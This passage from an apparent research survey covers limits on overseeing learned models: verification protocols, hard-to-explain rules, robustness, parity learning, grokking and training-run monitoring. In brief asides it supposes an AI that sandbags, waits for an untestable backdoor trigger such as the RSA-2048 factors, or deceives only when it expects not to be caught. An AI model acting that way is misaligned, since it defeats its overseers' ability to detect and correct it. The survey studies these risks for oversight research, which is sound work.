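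An outside auditor would also need to know that the record was genuine. Alam and Saalmann describe cryptographic proofs that a developer followed an agreed training procedure, but these still require too much computation for large models and can't show that the training data were trustworthy. Such a proof would not rule out deceptive alignment either, since it can arise even when the developer follows the procedure exactly.

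## Is checking a learner sometimes as hard as learning?

The theorems about backdoors concern an overseer that must judge a model's output on one suspicious input. An overseer may also need to confirm that a model is as good as its developer claims, distinguish a model's outputs from real data, restate in human terms what a model has learned, or correct its mistakes. Learning theorists have studied each of these tasks and found that some take far less data or computation than the learning did, while others are infeasible even when the learning was easy.

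### Checking another learner's model

A client who pays a company to train a model may want to confirm that the result is good, using much less data than the company did. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this, called PAC verification. It checks the result rather than the procedure, because training can go badly even when the company follows the agreed procedure. A verifier with little data exchanges messages with a prover that has done the learning. If the prover is honest, the verifier should almost always end up with a model whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best function in the class. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier should almost never accept a worse model, however much computation the prover has.

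Checking is easy if the verifier knows that some function in the class is perfect. It tests the proposed model on fresh examples and accepts if the error rate is low enough. About 150/ε² examples give 90% confidence, so for ε = 10% the verifier needs about 15,000, regardless of the class. Learning takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, which can be arbitrarily large. But like PAC learning, the test allows rare failures.

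When no function in the class is perfect, a model that is wrong 15% of the time could be the best available or a very poor one. Before accepting it, the verifier needs evidence that no function in the class does much better. An overseer has the same problem with a model that may be underperforming on purpose.

For the rule "spoiled if warmer than t", that evidence can be short. Suppose the prover reports that 10% of vaccine shipments never got above 5°C but spoiled anyway, and another 10% got above 8°C and were fine. Any threshold below 5°C is wrong about the whole second group, and any other threshold is wrong about the whole first group. So every threshold is wrong about at least 10% of shipments. The verifier can check the two percentages on a small sample without looking for the best threshold.

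Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to d separate thresholds, such as the temperatures at which d different vaccines spoil. Learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, but the verifier needs only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The prover describes the whole pattern of errors, and the verifier tests whether the data fit that description, partly by counting repeats. For example, data spread evenly over 10,000 possibilities produce half as many repeats as data spread over 5,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to detect the difference. The guarantee is weaker than before, since the accepted model's error rate may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε.

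Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which the prover is almost no help. Learning and verifying it both take about d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In the hard case, the correct label is always 1, but every function in the class outputs 0 on exactly half of the possible inputs. The best function is the one whose zeros fall on the least common inputs, so the verifier has to find out for itself which inputs are common. The class is artificial, because its functions are chosen at random.

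Even for favourable classes, the saving has a limit. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites an earlier theorem that a verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples if it must work for any data distribution. For a network with a VC dimension d of a trillion and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the verifier would need at least 10^10 examples, compared with about 10^16 for learning from scratch.

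Bun and colleagues reach this limit for functions that output 1 on a union of k intervals, with a verifier that uses O(√k/ε²) examples. For unions of k separate rectangles, their bound grows as k^(6/7) times powers of log k. Because of the logarithms, this is less than learning requires only when k is very large, above roughly 10^24 in two dimensions.

### Letting the prover answer questions

A verifier can also use data that is easier to get than the prover's. Suppose the prover can get the right answer for any input it chooses, while the verifier gets only random examples. The verifier can send the prover 100 questions, one of which is a random example whose answer the verifier already knows. If each question looks random on its own, the prover can't tell which one is the test. A prover that lies about one answer per round has a 1% chance of being caught in each round, and a 99.3% chance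 of being caught at least once in 500 rounds.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this trick to verify functions made up of a few parity functions, which researchers believe are infeasible to learn from random examples alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) turns the trick into a general method. One of its protocols covers functions that depend on only k of their n input bits, and the number of examples the verifier needs doesn't grow with n.

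Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computation, the verifier needs only O(1/ε) labelled examples and polynomial time to obtain a near-optimal function from the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This is compatible with backdoors in that class being impossible to detect, because the prover does an exponentially large search and the verifier confirms only that the function is accurate on average.

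*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) considers algorithms that use the data only to compute averages. The number of samples the verifier needs grows with the logarithm of the number of averages, so it roughly doubles when an algorithm computes a million averages instead of a thousand.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) adds a second prover that argues for a rival model, much as in debate. If the verifier has only random labelled examples, it may still need on the order of 1/η of them to choose between two models that differ on a fraction η of inputs. For models that differ on one input in a million, that is about a million examples. The verifier can't refute a dishonest prover's claim that the worse model is perfect until it draws an input on which the models differ. An honest opponent could name such an input, but this helps only if the verifier can find out the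 right answer for that input.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar limit for a verifier that can run a model but can't look inside it. The verifier needs on the order of 1/g² samples to tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones when the two standards differ by g, provided that neither standard is close to 0 or 1. The bound doesn't apply to an overseer that can read the weights, which is the kind ARC has in mind.

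An overseer might also have to learn how to check. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies learners that see examples of correct step-by-step reasoning and must pick a verifier from a set H of candidates. In the easier settings, about log |H| examples are enough. If the verifier has to be sound, so that it doesn't accept faulty reasoning, the learner can need a number of examples proportional to |H|. With a million candidates, about 20 examples are enough in the easier settings, but a sound verifier can require hundreds of thousands. This happens in a worst case where only one candidate is sound and examples of correct reasoning do little to identify it.

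### Telling a generator's output from the real thing

Cryptography provides a sharper gap between producing something and recognising it. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose it turns 100 bits into 200. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a truly random string is almost never one of its outputs. An overseer with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and check whether any output matched a given string, but this would take about 10^30 runs, while producing an output takes only one.

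This matters for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The hope is that once no discriminator can tell the difference, the generator has learned the true distribution. This is a version of the matching claim, with the discriminator as the overseer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, prove that a discriminator can be much larger and deeper than a generator and still do almost no better than guessing at telling the generator's output from the target distribution. The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist, meaning ones in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. Under that assumption, for a wide range of target distributions, some polynomial-size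 generator with a constant number of layers fools every polynomial-size discriminator whose output doesn't change too sharply with its input.

Yet the generator's distribution stays at least a fixed distance from the target. Chen and colleagues measure this distance with Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the samples to turn one distribution into the other. In the simplest case, the generator receives m random bits, so it has at most 2^m different outputs, while the target is spread over far more points.

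They also built a generator of this kind from a well-known candidate, in which each output bit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ modulo 2 for some choice of five seed bits. A discriminator trained by standard methods couldn't tell its output from uniformly random bits. A better discriminator might succeed. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary GAN training would ever produce such a generator. A proof without the cryptographic assumption would be hard to find, because even for a very restricted family of discriminators it could settle questions about circuits that were open in 2022.

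The result applies to an overseer that sees only samples. In the simplest case, an overseer that can inspect the generator can count its seed bits and conclude that it has too few possible outputs. If the overseer also has the seed behind a particular sample, it can rerun the generator to confirm that the sample came from it.

### Putting what was learned into human terms

Suppose a shipment spoils if it was hot and slow, or wet and torn, or old and shaken. With a letter for each property, the rule is

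> (a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)

This is a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, an "or" of three "ands". In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn all such formulas from random examples if it must state its answer as a three-term formula. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly, and most theorists consider RP = NP about as unlikely as P = NP. The theorem holds for any fixed number of terms greater than one.

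The proof turns a scheduling problem into a learning problem. Suppose four exams have to fit into three time slots, and every pair except exams 1 and 4 has a student in common. Each exam gives a positive example in which its own variable is 0 and the others are 1. Each clashing pair gives a negative example in which both of their variables are 0. One valid timetable puts exams 1 and 4 in the first slot, exam 2 in the second and exam 3 in the third. For each slot, write a term containing the variables of all the exams that are not in it:

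> (x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄)

This formula accepts all four positive examples and rejects all five negative ones. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid timetable. An efficient learner could therefore solve every scheduling problem of this kind. These problems are NP-complete, so a fast method for them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

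Pitt and Valiant also show that the difficulty disappears if the learner can answer in a richer form. Every three-term formula is equivalent to an "and" of clauses, each of which takes one variable from every term. The spoilage rule becomes

> (a or c or e) and (a or c or f) and (a or d or e) and (a or d or f) and (b or c or e) and (b or c or f) and (b or d or e) and (b or d or f)

A learner can find a rule in this form by starting with every possible clause of up to three variables or their negations, about 1.3 million clauses for 100 variables, and crossing out each one that is false for some spoiled shipment in the data. The true rule's clauses are never crossed out, and any wrong clause that remains is probably one that spoiled shipments rarely violate, so the remaining clauses together make an accurate rule.

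The original formula lists three causes of spoilage, but no clause in the second version is a cause. This is a problem for an overseer who needs answers in human concepts. The learner has an accurate rule, and a short translation of it exists, but no efficient method can find such translations in general unless RP = NP, because combining that method with the learner would give an efficient way to learn three-term formulas. So a simple explanation can be infeasible to find even when the model itself is easy to find. Checking a proposed explanation is still easy, because the overseer only has to compare it with the data.

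Allowing somewhat longer answers doesn't fix this. For example, formulas with ten terms remain infeasible to learn even if the answer can have 17.

The theorem is about worst cases, and Pitt and Valiant prove hardness only for particular distributions of examples. With only six properties, a computer could try every three-term formula. The theorem also doesn't limit an overseer that accepts explanations in any form, as ARC does. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* notes that, in general, a class infeasible to learn in one form may be easy to learn in another.

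### Correcting a flaw that is easy to find

Adversarial training assumes that once an adversary has found a model's failures, training can produce a model without them. This assumption is false for some tasks.

A classifier is robust if it still gives the right answer after a small change to the input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four possible reasons why accurate classifiers often lack this property: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They construct a task for which the problem is computation. A simple linear classifier is accurate and easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust one. But any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs exponentially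 many averages to find a robust classifier. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, later replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a simple form of the cryptographic task. Inputs in the first class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and inputs in the second are a 1 followed by truly random bits. A classifier that reads only the first bit is always right. But if an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to tell the generator's output from random bits, which no efficient learner can learn to do. A fast robust classifier does exist, because the generator has a secret trapdoor that makes its output easy to tell from random bits.

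Anyone can easily expose the flaw here by changing one bit. A good replacement of reasonable size also exists, but training can't find it in a reasonable time. The case therefore fails Hubinger's requirement that training be able to find a good model, and a stronger adversary would not change that.

In that version, the classifier with the trapdoor tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits. Degwekar and colleagues use error-correcting codes to raise that number to an eighth of all the bits. An efficient learner still can't do noticeably better than guessing once the attacker has changed the input. This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

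Computationally hard problems can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which every input carries a digital signature, and the classifier refuses to answer if the signature doesn't match. To fool it, an attacker would have to change the input and forge a new signature. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature, but an efficient one can't. An adversary searching on the developers' behalf would also fail, even though bad inputs exist close to ordinary ones. As with the trigger that contains the factors of RSA-2048, the classifier is safe only as long as nobody obtains such an input.

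All of these tasks are artificial, and there is some reason to think that natural ones are different. Degwekar and colleagues prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be turned into a one-way function. If the task has certain further properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if sorting images into categories produced new cryptography. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an undiscovered algorithm may be able to learn it efficiently. However, their definition of "hard to learn" is strict, because it requires a single efficient attacker that defeats every efficient learner. Their argument doesn't rule out natural tasks that are hard in a weaker sense and produce no cryptography.

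## Could gradient descent produce the hard cases?

Most of the functions that defeat an overseer in the impossibility theorems come from a designer who knows a secret, such as the key behind an obfuscated circuit or the trapdoor in a pseudorandom generator. Gradient descent uses no such secret and adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. If it can't produce functions like these, the theorems may have little bearing on the models developers train.

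### Why gradient descent is slow to learn parities

The best evidence that gradient descent is a weak searcher comes from parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Suppose each input has 50 random bits and its label is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 41. A learner has to work out from labeled examples which bits determine the label.

A learner that guesses all three bits correctly predicts every label. If it guesses bits 3, 17 and 42, only some of which are right, it predicts exactly half the labels, the same as if all three were wrong. The learner therefore gets no signal that a partly correct guess is closer to the answer.

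This is a problem for any method that learns from averages. In 1998, Michael Kearns described such methods with the statistical query model. The learner chooses a quantity that depends on one example, such as "1 if bit 3 equals the label, and 0 otherwise", and receives only its approximate average over the data, never the individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is the average of the loss's derivatives over the data.

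To find a parity of k bits among n, such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries, up to a factor that depends on k. Because of that factor, the number of possible sets of k bits is a better guide to difficulty. For n = 50, there are 19,600 sets of three bits and about 10.3 billion sets of ten, so finding a ten-bit parity is roughly half a million times as hard as finding a three-bit one. Thirty-four labels contain enough information to pick one set out of 10.3 billion, so lack of data isn't the obstacle.

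Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close real training comes to this limit. They trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, where the correct answer depended on only two to four of the bits. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the training runs in almost every setting succeeded within 100,000 steps, and the time required grew roughly in line with the limit. Ordinary training can therefore learn small parities, but the difficulty rises steeply with k, the number of bits that matter.

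*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two gaps in Kearns's theorem. The theorem lets an adversary choose the small errors in the averages, and it shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. The paper closes both gaps for networks with one hidden layer, random starting weights and random noise in each update. In this setting, learning any particular parity of k bits takes a number of training steps exponential in k, although k + 1 neurons are enough to compute it. At typical settings, the constants in the proof make this bound meaningful only for parities of hundreds of bits.

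### What an overseer can do instead

An overseer doesn't have to search by following averages. Let s₁ be 1 if bit 1 counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other bits. Each example then gives an equation, with all arithmetic modulo 2. For instance, suppose the inputs have three bits, and 110 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 001 has label 1. Then

> s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₃ = 1

so s₂ is 1 and s₁ is 0, and the function is the parity of bits 2 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves larger systems in the same way. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the answer with a probability of about 99.9%. Solving the equations takes on the order of 100,000 elementary operations, whether three bits count or ten.

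An overseer that can run the function on inputs of its choice has an even easier task. It can flip one bit at a time and see whether the output changes, which takes 51 runs.

If ordinary training can find only functions that are detectable from averages, an overseer that can use any known algorithm has a large advantage over training on problems like this.

But the overseer has to suspect that the function is a parity before it sets up the equations. Gaussian elimination also fails if some labels are wrong, because a few false equations can make the solution wrong. According to Barak and colleagues, theorists believe that finding a noisy parity from random examples takes about n^k steps by any method, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this. An overseer that can query the function could still repeat the bit-flipping test on many inputs.

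Gradient descent can also be powerful if it computes gradients precisely enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that with b examples in each batch, a precision finer than 1/(8b) lets gradient descent imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. For batches of 1,000, that means about 13 bits of precision. With much coarser gradients or much larger batches, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

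The imitation needs a network whose design and starting weights already contain the machinery for running the algorithm. Such networks, which Shoshani and Shamir call "contrived", still need a designer, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights.

The best argument that training won't produce an obfuscated trigger is that such a trigger works only when all its parts are in place, and a half-finished one doesn't lower the loss. Kaneko's poisoning experiments are consistent with this, since the language models never learned the trigger rule based on a secret weighted sum.

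### Networks that are hard to read by accident

A network can be hard to analyze even if nobody has hidden anything in it. The Alignment Research Center trained its AlgZoo networks in the ordinary way on simple tasks, and it still can't fully explain one with 432 parameters.

ARC uses surprise accounting to measure what is missing. An explanation adds bits of surprise to the total whenever it relies on checking something that could have turned out otherwise. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

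Explaining the ten-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 for confirming that two coefficients nearly match in each of the other two regions. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimization. In a much deeper network, checking every region would take far more bits than the weights contain, so fully explaining it requires finding some structure that makes most of those checks unnecessary.

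Training also misses tidy solutions. ARC's trained 32-parameter network is right 98.5% of the time. After analysing it, the researchers built one by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for the mess. It studies networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so each network draws one picture, and each neuron's behaviour can also be shown as a picture. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images by selecting the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

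The two networks had the same output but different internal structures. The bred network had mostly separate parts for separate features of the image. The trained network split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated features together. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code, full of duplicated logic and special cases. They propose that large models have the same problem, but they directly compared only small networks that generate pictures.

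Training may not always produce messy representations. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), cites networks that have learned modular arithmetic as strong evidence that training can also produce good ones.

A network can also be messy without being obfuscated. The methods tried so far have failed on the AlgZoo networks, but a better algorithm might explain them. This evidence makes ARC's bet that explanations can be found look less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the cases covered by the impossibility theorem.

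### Models that can reason

Training can get around the statistical query limit by using reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) illustrates this with the parity of four bits out of eight. The model computes the parity of two of the four bits, then of the other two, and then combines the results. If the training examples show every intermediate result, the model only has to find a pair of values at each step.

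For ten bits out of 50, this takes nine steps. Even if each step can use earlier results as well as the original bits, there are only about 13,000 candidate pairs in total, compared with 10.3 billion sets of ten.

The model may not need to keep writing the steps down. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a hidden parity with written steps and then, as training gradually removes the steps, learn to answer without them. The finished model computes a function that direct training would be very unlikely to find.

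In these proofs, the steps come from someone who already knows which bits determine the answer. Without such help, reinforcement learning can fail. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that, on a task made of a chain of parities, a model trained on examples and then by standard reinforcement learning almost never produces a fully correct answer, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The model succeeds if training reveals part of the worked solution and leaves it to complete the rest.

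*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves something more favourable, that reinforcement learning does find parities through intermediate results. But the analysis uses the sign of the exact expected gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. A real training run must estimate the gradient from samples, and noise in the estimate could hide a gradient that small.

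A capable model could provide the missing help itself. It could recognise that a problem is a system of equations, write a program for Gaussian elimination, and learn from the program's answers. A model with its own goals could also decide to wait for the factors of RSA-2048, because it understands that nobody can produce them in a test. Gradient descent would then only have to produce a model that can plan, rather than discover that trigger through many small improvements in the loss.

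The weakness of gradient descent therefore offers less protection as models become better at reasoning. Better reasoning also helps the overseer, which can use models with the same abilities. The overseer could also use a full training record, which would include any steps that a model wrote down before it learned to do without them.

### Does a model change gradually enough to follow?

ARC's argument for building an explanation during training assumes that each training step requires only a small revision to the explanation. Gradient descent changes the weights gradually, but a model's performance can improve suddenly.

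In 2022, researchers described networks that fit all their training examples, stayed near chance on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly began answering those correctly too. They called this grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added numbers modulo a fixed number. The network used trigonometric identities, and the circuit that did this had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

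Accuracy doesn't show such progress because it counts only whether the top answer is right. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the probability it gives to the right one rises steadily from 1% to 99%. Its accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability passes 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that any smooth score can produce a jump if the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold.

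Barak and colleagues found the same kind of hidden progress in learning parities. Suppose the parity depends on four of 51 bits, and a neuron starts with a weight of 1 on every bit. By their formula, the gradient on each of the four relevant weights is about 0.0011 in size, compared with 0.00007 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the relevant weights about 16 times as hard, though someone estimating the gradients from random examples would need several million to identify the four bits reliably.

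Small pushes like these can add up long before accuracy improves. Barak and colleagues saw no lucky early successes in a million training runs, though random guessing would sometimes have produced them.

These examples support the premise of gradual change but don't establish it. A small change in the weights can require a long addition to the explanation, as it did when a predictor began to mix in a second way of predicting.

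A model's own decisions can also act as a threshold, so that its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability grows gradually. Suppose a model gets steadily better at judging whether people would catch it deceiving them, and attempts deception only when it expects to succeed. Training could penalise a clumsy early attempt, but a cautious model would never make one. A model that learns during a long task can also change its plans without any change to its weights.

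### Measuring progress without knowing the answer

Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit because they already knew what it would become. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive the measures for this kind of tracking from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. An overseer monitoring a training run in progress doesn't have the finished mechanism to derive them from.

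Barak and colleagues measured how far a network's weights had moved from their starting values, which distinguished learning a parity from training on random labels. But this measure doesn't identify what the network is learning, and it isn't reliable on other tasks.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers between 0 and 47 had the same parity (both odd or both even). The distance the weights had moved levelled off early. After a plateau of thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), even a measure based on the correct rule began to improve only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

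Lin and Wang got an earlier signal by temporarily changing the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each training step. They copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, restored the original setting, and recorded when the copy learned to generalise. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, more decay reliably made the copy generalise sooner, and this pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the original network reached 90% accuracy.

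The overseer can run this test without knowing the solution, but it would make a poor warning system. One example run needed 3,310 copies, and the overseer can see the pattern only after training each copy until it generalises.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use a measure that takes less work to apply. They group a network's activations by the correct label and ask how many random dimensions are enough to keep the groups separable by flat boundaries. A smaller number means a more robust representation. On modular addition, combinations of permutations, and parities of three bits out of 40, between 5% and 50% of the measure's improvement on test data came before accuracy began to rise. The measure needs correct labels. It can show that a representation is improving, but not which algorithm the network is learning.

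Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, come closer to identifying what a model is learning. They split the change in loss on each example into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights, then group examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction. They tested this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, and 97% of the digits in one group required carrying a 1. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, that share never rose above about 51%.

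The method found this skill without anyone specifying it in advance. It also showed that more than a third of the groups improved suddenly after the model's overall loss had flattened out, which is a reason to doubt that a smooth loss curve means smooth learning.

An overseer could use this method to decide which parts of a training run to study, but a person still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. The groups also depend on loss curves from the whole run, so the method is better suited to studying a finished run than to supervising one live. Kangaslahti and colleagues used models with 9 million and 40 million parameters and measured the arithmetic model every 20 steps. They warn that measuring this often may be infeasible for larger models.
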